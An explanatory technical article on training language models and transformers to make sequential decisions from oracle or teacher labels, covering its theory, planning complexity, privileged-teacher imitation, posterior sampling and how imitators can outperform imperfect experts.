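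The prompt again contained oracle demonstrations, which lead to the goal, so the model didn't have to search. It had to work out the goal's position from the demonstrations and go there. The average also doesn't show how the model fell short. A model would score 87 if it reached every goal five steps late, or if it failed completely on one of the 20 goals and matched the oracle on the rest.

Nor was this pure imitation of an optimal policy. For each goal, the training data mixed 10 oracle episodes with 100 random ones. If the random actions counted in the loss like any other token, the model was learning mostly to act at random. Suppose the prompt makes the goal clear and only one first move is right. The oracle's episodes always contain that move and the random ones contain it a fifth of the time, so its share of the training data is

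$$\frac{10}{110}+\frac{100}{110}\times\frac15\approx 27\%$$

Each of the other four actions has a probability of 18%. The agent would wander if its actions were sampled from these probabilities, but the model always takes its most probable action, which is still the oracle's. The random episodes also include the results of actions all over the grid, unlike the oracle's episodes. Zhang and colleagues report no run without the random episodes, so it is unclear how much these episodes contributed.

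### Two sources of error

To explain why fine-tuning works, the researchers analyse a much simpler system, a single attention layer without the usual softmax. They assume that the optimal Q-function is linear, $Q^*(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),w\rangle$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features and the weights $w$ differ from task to task. The prompt contains $M$ examples, each a feature vector $x_i$ with its exact optimal Q-value $y_i$. The layer must predict the Q-value for a new vector $x_q$.

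Building on earlier work on in-context regression, they show that the trained layer computes

$$\hat Q(x_q)=x_q^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i x_i\Big)$$

This is close to ordinary least-squares regression, with the examples in the prompt as its data. The matrix $\Gamma$ sits in the layer's weights and depends on $N$, the number of examples in each training prompt. The mean squared error satisfies

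$$\varepsilon_Q\le\underbrace{\frac{(d+1)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{M}}_{\text{in-context estimation error}}+\underbrace{\frac{(1+2d+d^2\kappa)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N^2}}_{\text{training-length bias}}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the features, $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is their total variance and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

The estimation error arises because a few examples give only a noisy estimate of a new task, and more examples at test time reduce this error. The bias comes from training on prompts of limited length. When training prompts are short, shrinking every estimate towards zero reduces the error, and the layer applies the same shrinkage even when the test prompt is long. For ten uncorrelated features with variance 1, training on 20 examples per prompt shrinks the estimates by 35%, and training on 150 shrinks them by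 7%.

Two demonstrations of ten periods give *M* = 20, and 15 training episodes of ten periods give *N* = 150. With the same ten features, the estimation error is 5.5 and the bias is 0.05, so only more demonstrations would help much here.

An error in the Q-values costs reward when it makes a worse action look best. By the performance-difference identity, these losses add up over the episode to at most

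$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2T\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{on}}\,\varepsilon_Q}$$

without discounting. In the example this is at least 47, although a typical Q-value is only about 3. The bound shows which quantities matter, but it can't predict the measured gaps.

The constant $C_{\mathrm{on}}$ depends on a large assumption, that the layer's errors in the states its own policy reaches are at most a fixed multiple of its errors on ordinary examples. The assumption itself limits how much mistakes can compound. Zhang and colleagues found that the final inequality held in all 63 configurations they simulated, but they drew the features at each step independently of earlier actions, so a mistake could not lead to a worse state.

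The theory also assumes a stronger oracle than the experiments use. In the theory, every example in the prompt includes the optimal Q-value, which is how much the action is worth over the rest of the episode. Someone must already have solved the task to supply these values. For the battery at level 1 with two periods left, such a prompt would list 0.18 beside charging or 0.133 beside working. The prompts in the experiments show an action, the immediate reward (−0.02 for charging) and the next level, so the model has to infer the action's longer-term value.

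The theory and the experiments also treat the amount of training data differently. *Preparing AI for Sequential Decision-Making*, a Public Impact Analytics Science blog post on the study, explains that the bias shrinks as the model trains on more trajectories. In the formula, these are trajectories per task. The number of tasks doesn't appear because the analysis assumes an unlimited supply. The experiments instead vary the number of tasks, from 100 to 3,200, and keep 15 trajectories for each, so the theory doesn't explain the improvement in the experiments.

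### The price of an optimal label

The researchers acknowledge that an oracle may be hard to compute, but this limitation doesn't arise with an exact gauge. Backward induction considers every combination of period, state, action and possible next state, so the battery with ten periods takes at most 10 × 10 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 multiplications. All 3,200 training tasks together need about ten million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) states that the work is of order $K^4$ if the numbers of states and actions and the horizon are all at most $K$, so doubling all three makes the work 16 times as large.

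With the faulty gauge, each period after the first reading adds one of three actions and one of ten new readings, so the number of possible continuations grows thirtyfold. Before the tenth decision there can be

$$30^9\approx 2\times10^{13}$$

of them, or about 20 trillion, for each first reading. (The earlier figure of five trillion covers all ten first readings but counts the two identical charge actions as one.) Five more periods would multiply the number by about 24 million.

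A solver can avoid listing histories by working with beliefs rounded to a grid, but then the number of states becomes the problem. Rounding the ten probabilities to multiples of 10% leaves 92,378 possible beliefs, and rounding to multiples of 1% leaves about 4.3 trillion. Zhang and colleagues describe their training policies as "(approximately) optimal", and they report that even on a device with ten energy levels, the runs with ambiguous models took noticeably more computation than the others because of the backward induction.

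Besides computing time, backward induction requires the transition probabilities, which nobody knows for a patient. One has to estimate a model from records first, so the labels are optimal only for that estimate. The ambiguous version of the task addresses this problem, but its oracle takes more computation.

### Hard in the worst case

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning takes polynomial time with full observation but is PSPACE-complete with partial observation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in PSPACE, including all the NP-complete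 problems, and few researchers expect that.

They also proved that, even with unlimited computation in advance, it is most likely impossible to carry out an optimal policy for every such problem with polynomial time and memory at each decision. This limit applies to fine-tuned networks, which are trained for a long time and then have to decide quickly. In the worst case, probably no network of reasonable size could follow the optimal policy, even if it were trained on perfect labels.

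Nearly optimal labels can also be hard to compute. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the optimum.

Full observation makes planning easy only if the input lists every state. A room with 50 light switches can be described briefly, but it has about a quadrillion states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that when the description is very compact, the optimal policy provably cannot be computed in polynomial time.

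Classical planning uses such descriptions. A state is a set of true conditions, such as "block C is on block A", and each action has conditions it requires and conditions it changes. Nothing is random or hidden, yet Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether one exists with at most *k* steps. With *n* conditions there are up to $2^n$ states, and the shortest plan may pass through exponentially many of them. The result holds even if every action requires at most two conditions and changes at most two.

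These theorems concern the hardest instances of a general problem, and a particular family of tasks can be much easier. In the blocks world, where an arm moves blocks one at a time to rearrange stacks, a planner can always reach the goal by putting every misplaced block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move it at least once, so the plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. But finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* finds that in many of the standard test domains, too, some plan is easy to find but an optimal one is not. An oracle that gives good but not necessarily optimal actions can therefore need very little computation in domains where an optimal oracle is infeasible.

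Typical instances may also be easy. Bylander suggests judging planners by their average running time and mentions his own result that most instances can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how they arise.

In the hard cases used by one of the classic proofs about planning under partial observation, the planner gets no information about the hidden state, whereas a gauge that is right 80% of the time gives it a lot. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) shows that if observations are informative enough, old ones soon stop mattering and the planner needs only a short window of recent history. The running time is then quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only like a logarithm of the problem's size, or a power of that logarithm. Dobson and colleagues reach a similar result from a weaker assumption, that one can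 guess the state from a single observation with some fixed chance of being right. With the 80% gauge, three independent readings in a row are all wrong less than 1% of the time. Their planner has no way to identify which readings were right, so it keeps a probability for each possible length of time since the last correct one.

Such guarantees describe how computation grows with the size of the problem, and they can be useless for a small task. For the 80% gauge, Golowich and colleagues' bound on the influence of old information takes 11 periods to fall below 0.1, but the battery episode lasts only ten.

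Golowich and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time planner exists even for informative observations, provided that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, so the proof no longer rules out a polynomial-time planner for these tasks, and one may exist. The PSPACE results don't depend on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't make labels easier to compute today. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

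One way to collect labels is to give the solver a time limit and drop every task it doesn't finish. The training set then contains only tasks that were easy to solve, so the model gets no training on the harder tasks it will be given in use.

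## When the oracle knows more than the model

Much of the difficulty of computing an optimal label comes from information hidden from the solver. For the battery with the faulty gauge, planning is hard for a solver that has only the readings but easy for one that can see the true level. Anyone who runs a simulator can read its hidden state, so a privileged oracle, which sees that state, is often the easiest source of labels. But its choices depend on things the model never sees. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) calls learning from such an oracle asymmetric imitation learning.

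### The average of the oracle's actions

Write $z$ for what the oracle knows and the model does not, such as the true energy level. The same history $h$ can then appear in the training data with different labels, because $z$ differs. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model outputs the oracle's action probabilities averaged over $z$:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,\pi_o(a\mid h,z)$$

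Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. They call it policy averaging, and they call the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove a version for transformers that act on a record of interactions, and bound the error that remains with finite data. If the oracle is UCB1, which uses only the record, there is nothing to average and the model learns UCB1 itself. If the oracle looks up the best job, the model learns the probability that each job is the best.

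Averaging the oracle's action labels ignores how much better one action is than another. Suppose the battery has two periods left, *p* is 0.8, and the readings leave a 60% chance of level 1 and a 40% chance of level 7. An oracle that sees the level charges at level 1 and works at level 7, so 60% of the labels for this history are "charge". A model that takes its most probable action therefore charges and earns 0.447 on average. Working would earn 0.667 on average, because it earns 0.62 more than charging if the level is 7 and only 0.047 less if the level is 1. Averaging the oracle's Q-values instead of its actions would give the right answer here.

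### Exploring by sampling the label

Lee and colleagues turned this averaging into a method. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), the comparison system in the battery experiments, receives a set $D$ of transitions from one task and a query state $s$. The label $a^*$ is the optimal action for that task in that state. With $D_j$ for the first $j$ transitions, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(a^*\mid s,D_j)\Big]$$

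The sum trains the network to predict the label from both short and long records. The oracle is given the task, while the network has to infer it from the transitions, which may come from any policy, including a random one.

In a bandit, the best job depends only on the task, so the ideal model gives each job the probability, given the record, that it is the best. Drawing an action from these probabilities is exactly Thompson sampling. In the earlier example with three jobs, an ideal model trained on uniformly distributed success rates would usually choose job A, but 18% of the time it would choose job C, which has had only five tries. Although no label is an exploratory action, the model explores because it gives several jobs some probability of being the best and samples from them. If it always took the most probable action, as Zhang and colleagues' model does, it would stay with A.

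Lee and colleagues trained DPT on five-armed bandits whose mean rewards they drew uniformly between 0 and 1. Over 500 rounds on new bandits, its regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling, even at noise levels it had not trained on. It also worked from a fixed record it had not collected. In Darkroom, the grid with a hidden goal, DPT received records of random play with an average total reward of 1.1 and earned 61.5 on goals absent from training. When a record included a visit to the goal, DPT went straight to it.

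Weihs and colleagues describe a task with several steps, in which an agent starts in the middle of a corridor that runs from −*N* to *N* and must reach a goal at one end. The agent sees only nearby cells, but its teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. An imitator trained on the teacher's labels for randomly visited cells can't tell which way to go, so it steps left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. With *N* = 10 and a view of one cell, it takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal, while an agent that picks a direction and keeps to it takes 19.

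Posterior sampling keeps to one direction because it draws one task per episode. Lee and colleagues reproduce this in their theorem by giving the model an extra input, the states and actions so far in the current episode. In training, these actions are the oracle's, so in the corridor a first step to the right makes "right" certain at the next step. If the network also fits the training distribution perfectly, the model's trajectories have the same distribution as those of posterior sampling. The DPT in the experiments lacks the extra input, so it only approximates posterior sampling on tasks with several steps.

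The theory also explains how DPT can learn faster than the algorithm that collected its data. If that algorithm chose its actions from the record alone, its choices determine only what evidence the model gets, and the model's inferences from that evidence depend on the training tasks. In the bandits with a structure common to all rewards, $d$ hidden numbers determine the reward of every action. Over $K$ rounds with $|A|$ actions, the regret bound is of order $\sqrt{|A|K}$ for Thompson sampling that ignores this structure and $d\sqrt K$ for DPT. With 1,000 actions and $d=5$, DPT's bound is about six times lower, ignoring constants and logarithms.

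### Do trained networks sample from a posterior?

A perfect fit to the training distribution is a strong assumption. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested real networks on bandits for two properties that a posterior sampler must have. First, the order of the record should make no difference, because only the number of tries and the total reward of each arm matter in the bandits they used. Second, the sampler's probabilities must stay the same on average when it generates further rounds from its own predictions. If it now gives arm A a probability of 60%, its probability for A after those rounds must still average 60%.

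DPT failed every test of the first property. Its action probabilities changed systematically when the researchers sorted a record by reward, and also when they replaced an arm's rewards with values near their average. DPT can't generate further rounds because it doesn't predict rewards, so the researchers built two variants that can. One failed every test of the second property, and the other failed all but two. A network that ignores order by design still failed when the researchers replaced the rewards, so sensitivity to order isn't the main cause of the failures.

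Each test of the first property compared 5,000 pairs of records, enough to detect small differences, so the tiny p-values show that the deviations are systematic but not that they are large. In Gaussian bandits, one variant failed the tests but had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling. For DPT itself, Chen and colleagues found a gap in regret where Lee and colleagues had reported a match. Posterior sampling is thus a good description of the loss function's target, but low regret in a bandit is not evidence that a network has learned it.

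### Two doors

Even a perfect posterior sampler can act badly, because it takes only actions that are optimal in some task. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and looking first reduces the reward by 0.1. The oracle is given the prize's location, so it opens that door at once. Half of its labels are "left", half are "right", and none are "look". The model therefore learns to open a door at random, which earns 0.5 on average. Looking first, then opening the door with the prize, earns 0.9.

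More demonstrations or a larger network would not help, because guessing already minimises the loss. DAgger would not help either, because its oracle could label the state after a look but would never recommend looking. The guarantees for imitation assume that the model can represent the oracle's policy, which is impossible here without the hidden information.

Cost-to-go labels assume that the oracle finishes the game, so they give no credit for information, which the oracle doesn't need. They still work when the model can only look or open a door. Looking is worth 0.9, while opening the left door is worth 1 or 0, an average of 0.5, so the model looks. But the labels fail if the model can also wait, which costs 0.05 and reveals nothing. The oracle can still open the correct door afterwards, so the label for waiting is 0.95. The model waits, and at the next step it waits again for the same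 reason. A solver with only the model's information would value waiting at 0.85, since it would still have to look.

Weihs and colleagues give a harsher version. A safe door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the agent can find only by trial and error. One of the other doors gives 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2. With four doors, its imitator gets an average reward of −0.67, while a policy that had learned the code would get 1. Reinforcement learning after such imitation starts from a policy trained to open the other doors, and the agent gets no reward for the safe door until it happens to enter the whole code. Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named such teachers in the title of their paper, *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*.

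Weihs and colleagues address this problem with ADVISOR, which trains a second network only to imitate the teacher, using only what the student can observe. The student imitates the teacher where this network confidently reproduces the teacher's action, and learns from reward elsewhere. In the two-door game, the student would learn from reward at the start and from the teacher after it has looked. Weihs and colleagues report that ADVISOR outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a range of tasks in grid worlds and 3D simulators. ADVISOR needs a reward signal as well as a teacher.

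The problem is milder when episodes repeat. If the prize stays behind the same door for 100 rounds and the prompt includes the results of earlier rounds, the model guesses in the first round and, if it finds nothing, opens the other door from then on. It earns 99.5 on average, against 99.9 for looking first. Trying a door now provides information as well as a possible reward, which is also why DPT does well in bandits. For MDPs with a finite number of states, Lee and colleagues show that regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

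This works only if the hidden facts stay the same and the model receives the results of its choices. If the prize moves at random every round, the model loses 0.4 per round however long it plays. Even when the prize stays fixed, learning can be slow. With 1,000 doors, the model opens about 500 wrong doors on average, even if a single look, at a penalty of 0.1, would have revealed the right one.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

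An oracle's actions also reveal some of what it knows, which can mislead a model trained on whole trajectories. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic only when a test shows a bacterial infection, and the test result is missing from the records. A model trained on these records learns, correctly, that patients who received the antibiotic had bacterial infections. For a new patient, the model may write "antibiotic" more or less at random. If it does, it then predicts the rest of the record as if the test had been positive.

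*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls such errors delusions. They occur when something hidden influences both the actions and the observations in the training data. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that only the effects of an action count as evidence about the task.

Lee and colleagues' theory avoids the problem by requiring that whoever collected the record had no privileged information. The extra input in their theorem is a useful exception. In the corridor, the model treats its own first step to the right as if the oracle had taken it, so it keeps going right. The inference is unfounded, but it keeps the model moving in one direction and lasts only until the episode ends.

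The fine-tuned battery model had no such protection. It was trained on optimal play, in which actions depend on *p*, so an action in the prompt is evidence about *p*. Random demonstrations make that evidence false, which may be another reason they raised the optimality gap so much.

### Labels from a teacher that has to guess

A teacher without privileged information will sometimes be wrong, but its labels can still be better for training than an oracle's. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of teacher on a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user chose. Each of the 624 possible users has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price.

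Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on conversations with either an oracle teacher or a Bayesian teacher. The oracle teacher knows the user's preferences and always recommends the flight the user will choose. The Bayesian teacher starts with all preferences equally likely, updates them by Bayes' rule and recommends its best guess. Its accuracy is 58% after one round and 81% after five. The table shows how often each model picked the user's flight after five rounds, where chance is 33%.

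| | Before training | Trained on true answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models trained on Bayesian guesses also did better on tasks they had not trained on, by 9 to 13 points for hotels and 3 to 12 points for web shopping.

A likely explanation for this result is that true answers are noisier labels than the Bayesian teacher's recommendations. If a history makes flight 1 the user's choice with probability 60%, then 40% of the oracle's labels for that history are other flights, and the model needs many similar histories to work out the average. The Bayesian teacher has already computed that average, so its label is always flight 1. With unlimited data, a model that averaged the true answers should end up with much the same recommendations as the teacher. The two-door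 problem can't explain the result, because the user reveals a choice whatever the assistant recommends, and the assistant therefore gets the same information from every recommendation.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside these models to see how they differ, mainly in the Gemma version. They measured Bayes accuracy, how often a model recommends the same flight as the Bayesian teacher, whether or not the user chose it. The model trained on the Bayesian teacher's guesses scored 0.84, and the one trained on true answers scored 0.69. This measure favours a model that was trained to copy the teacher, but the same model also scores higher in the table above, which measures accuracy against the users' actual choices.

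The researchers then trained linear probes, simple predictors that read a quantity from a network's internal activations. In the middle layers of both models, the probes recovered approximately correct beliefs about the user's preferences, and these were more accurate in the model trained on Bayesian guesses. When the researchers put the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight, Bayes accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.78 for the model trained on true answers, but only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the model trained on Bayesian guesses. The model trained on true answers therefore holds information about the user that its recommendations don't fully use.

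An intervention supports this reading. The researchers inserted a different belief into each network and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. On this balanced measure, the model trained on Bayesian guesses was right 77% of the time, while the other was right 52% of the time, close to chance.

The teacher in the flight task never has to decide what to find out. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) adds that decision. Its teacher keeps an approximate probability distribution over the hidden facts (a variational belief) and asks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Because the teacher isn't given the answer in advance, its records contain many actions that gather information, like looking behind the doors. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these records for three tasks: working out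 hidden logic circuits, recommending a film after ten comparisons, and guessing a secret word. One version of the student learned only to copy the teacher's actions, while the other also learned to write down the teacher's belief before acting.

| | Before training | Actions only | Beliefs and actions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All circuits solved | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
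| Attempts to guess the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Copying only the teacher's actions was enough for the circuits, where the answers to the questions make up most of the solution. With films, the student trained this way asked fairly useful questions but could not turn the answers into a recommendation. When the researchers applied the ideal calculation to the answers the student had collected, they recovered much of the teacher's success.

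The choice of questions mattered more consistently than the accuracy of the teacher's inference. Action-only students solved 92% of the circuits, but only 50% when their teacher asked random questions. A teacher with exact inference produced a worse student there than the approximate one did, and a 70-billion-parameter language model was a much worse teacher than either. Students trained on two of the tasks did about as badly on the third as the original model did. Each result comes from a single training run, and the method works only where someone can write down the possible hidden facts and how likely each answer is under them.

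### A privileged teacher that limits its corrections

Nobody can write such a model for most web or household tasks, but the training environment may still have a hidden state that a teacher can read. Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, present a method called LEAP that uses this state while restricting what the teacher may do with it. LEAP is a form of DAgger and has four steps:

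1. Fine-tune the student on demonstrations.
2. Let the student attempt the training tasks without the hidden state.
3. Give its failed attempts to a teacher that has the hidden state. The teacher rewrites the student's reasoning and actions, but its instructions forbid it to mention hidden facts. Every correction must rest on what the student had observed and on general principles.
4. Add the corrections to the training data, retrain the student and repeat from step 2.

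In one example, the student has to find two mobile phones and searches the drawers one by one. The teacher, GPT-4o, can see that a phone is on the desk. It corrects the action to "go to desk 1" and gives the reason that people often leave phones on desks.

Choudhury and Sodhi prove a bound that shows the trade-off. Write $\pi_E$ for the teacher and $\pi$ for the best student from the successive rounds:

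$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T}\ \ge\ \frac{J(\pi_E)}{T}-H(\pi_E)\,\big(\epsilon+\gamma_N\big)$$

Here $H(\pi_E)$ is the most that one wrong action can reduce the total reward if the teacher takes over afterwards, and $\gamma_N$ is an error from the training procedure that shrinks with more rounds. The term $\epsilon$ measures how far the teacher's actions are from those of the best policy that uses only the student's observations. A teacher that uses more hidden information gets more reward, which raises the first term, but its actions are harder for the student to reproduce, which raises $\epsilon$.

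The compromise is a teacher that stays as close as possible to the privileged one without straying too far from what the same teacher would do with only the history. Its action probabilities have the form

$$\pi(a\mid h,z)\ \propto\ \pi_E(a\mid z)\,\pi_E(a\mid h)^{\lambda}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the version without hidden information. In the two-door game, suppose the informed teacher opens the correct door 90% of the time and looks 10% of the time, while the uninformed one looks 98% of the time and opens each door 1% of the time. With $\lambda=1$, the products are 0.009 for the correct door and 0.098 for looking, so the compromise teacher looks 92% of the time. If the informed teacher never looked at all, the product would be zero and no choice of $\lambda$ could bring looking back. Choudhury and Sodhi had no access to GPT-4o's probabilities, so they used the instructions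 in step 3 to approximate this compromise.

The LEAP paper reports results on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. On 134 games unlike those in training, a student based on Llama-3-8B succeeded 65.7% of the time after training on the demonstrations, 91.0% after one round of corrections and 91.8% after three. GPT-4o succeeded in 65.7% of these games when it played without the hidden state, and this is the teacher that the paper's title refers to. The result doesn't show that the student could beat a GPT-4o that sees the hidden state.

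The student's success depended heavily on how much hidden information the corrections contained. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five sets of instructions for the teacher, ranging from no use of the hidden state to free use of it, and trained a student for one round with each. Success was 73.1% with no hidden information, 91.0% with the middle setting and 5.2% with free use, which was far below the student's starting level. The unrestricted teacher gave corrections such as going straight to stove burner 4 because the kettle is there, so a student learning from them has to state locations it has no way of knowing.

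Restricting the teacher was not enough by itself. When the same restricted teacher gave complete demonstrations instead of correcting the student's attempts, the student's success rate was only 42.5%. These demonstrations always succeeded, so they contained no examples of recovery from a mistake.

A strong teacher isn't always necessary. When Llama-3-8B corrected its own attempts using the hidden state, it also reached 91.8% on ALFWorld, where that state includes the objects' locations and a list of the best actions. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the hidden state reveals less, the student's score rose from 29.4 to 61.8 with GPT-4o as teacher but only to 39.8 when it taught itself.

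LEAP's hints work in these games partly because hidden facts follow patterns. Phones are often on desks, so a teacher can send the student to the desk for a reason that will also hold in other games. When the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, the teacher has no such reason to recommend one. The only useful correction is to look first, and the teacher has to recognise that the student needs to look even though the teacher already knows where the prize is.

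## How a model can outperform an imperfect teacher

The students in LEAP outperformed GPT-4o with the help of hidden facts. Without such help, a model that exactly copies an imperfect oracle's action probabilities should earn the same reward as the oracle. But some imitators earn more than any of their teachers, and one way this can happen is by learning from several teachers who make different mistakes.

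### Outvoting the mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study models that imitate a group and beat its best member. They assume that each training example comes from one of $k$ experts, picked at random. With unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss leads the model to the experts' average:

$$\bar f(a\mid s)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a\mid s)$$

A model that samples its actions from $\bar f$ earns the average of the experts' rewards. Plain imitation therefore never beats the best expert in this setting.

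Lowering the sampling temperature can change that. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely action approaches 1. If each expert always makes the same choice in a given state, this is the action that more experts choose than any other, so the model's choice matches the result of a vote among them.

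Suppose there are two possible actions in every state and three experts. The table shows how often each policy picks the right one.

| The three experts | Best expert | Sampling from the average | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independent mistakes | 70% | 70% | 78.4% |
| Each right 70% of the time, identical mistakes | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, independent mistakes | 90% | 70% | 79.2% |
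| Each right 40% of the time, independent mistakes | 40% | 40% | 35.2% |

In the top row, the vote is wrong only when at least two experts err in the same state. If the experts all make the same mistakes, voting can't correct them. In the third row, the two weaker experts sometimes outvote the strong one, so the model beats the average expert but not the best. When experts are usually wrong, voting makes the model's decisions worse.

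If experts' mistakes are scattered, the right action can be the most likely one in the average of their policies even without a majority. Suppose there are ten possible moves, and each of three experts plays perfectly in a different third of all positions and at random elsewhere. In any position, the average gives the right move a probability of 40% and each wrong move less than 7%. Sampling from the average therefore picks the right move 40% of the time, the same as any single expert. At a temperature of 0.5 this rises to 80%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

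Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training small, 50-million-parameter transformers on games from the online server Lichess, played by people rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained each game's moves and result, but not the board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on the 1000 and 1300 groups played at a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their data.

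Most of the benefit came from a few positions. In games played by the model from the weakest group, a near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average compared with ordinary sampling, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the explanation because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and they don't all blunder in the same way.

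The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data. In common positions, the recorded moves varied less as the rating limit rose. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes such errors. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three datasets and from positions that occur often, mainly in openings and endgames. The two models that did outperform their players both reached ratings near 1500, so the results could also reflect a limit on how well a small network can play without seeing the board.

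### Specialists

The argument that sampling can't beat the best expert assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply the data for every state. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop this assumption. They call the voting effect skill denoising and add two other mechanisms, skill selection and skill generalisation.

Skill selection works when experts mostly contribute data on what they know. Suppose a cardiologist and an oncologist each choose the right treatment in 90% of cases in their own field and 30% in the other's. If cases divide equally between the fields, each doctor is right 60% of the time. Now let each doctor supply 80% of the records in their own field. A model that samples from the records is right in

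$$0.8\times 90\%+0.2\times 30\%=78\%$$

of cases, without any lowering of the temperature. If both doctors had treated equal numbers of each kind of patient, the figure would be 60%. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both by sampling only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_x(a)$ is expert $a$'s expected reward on case $x$ and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of the data on that case that comes from $a$. On average, the better expert for a case has to be the one who supplies more of its data.

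They tested both mechanisms by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on text by simulated experts about invented facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. In the selection experiments, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

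Skill generalisation means answering questions that no single expert could answer. For example, naming the country where a book's author was born may require one expert's knowledge of books and another's knowledge of people. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy passed 60% when it first wrote down the intermediate fact, such as the author's name. Each step then needs only one expert's knowledge, so the problem becomes skill selection again.

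Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out skill discovery. They don't define the term, but it probably means gaining an ability that none of the experts has and that no combination of their knowledge provides. For a decision maker, this could mean finding a good action that no teacher ever takes, which a vote among the teachers could not select.

### An inaccurate copy of UCB

When the teacher is a single algorithm such as UCB, the training data has no conflicting choices from which the model could learn the majority choice. UCB always makes the same choice given the same record, so lowering the temperature of a perfect copy would change nothing. A student can still outperform such a teacher if its departures from the teacher's choices happen to help.

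In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report such a case. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with three billion and seven billion parameters on five-armed bandits. Before each choice, the prompt listed how many times the model had tried each arm and the arm's average reward. The model reasoned in writing and then named an arm. In the main experiment, the arms' mean rewards came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each arm's rewards varied around its mean with variance 1.

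The teacher chose the arm with the largest value of

$$\bar\mu_t(a)+0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_t(a)}}$$

Its exploration bonus is roughly a third as large as that of UCB1, so this teacher explores less.

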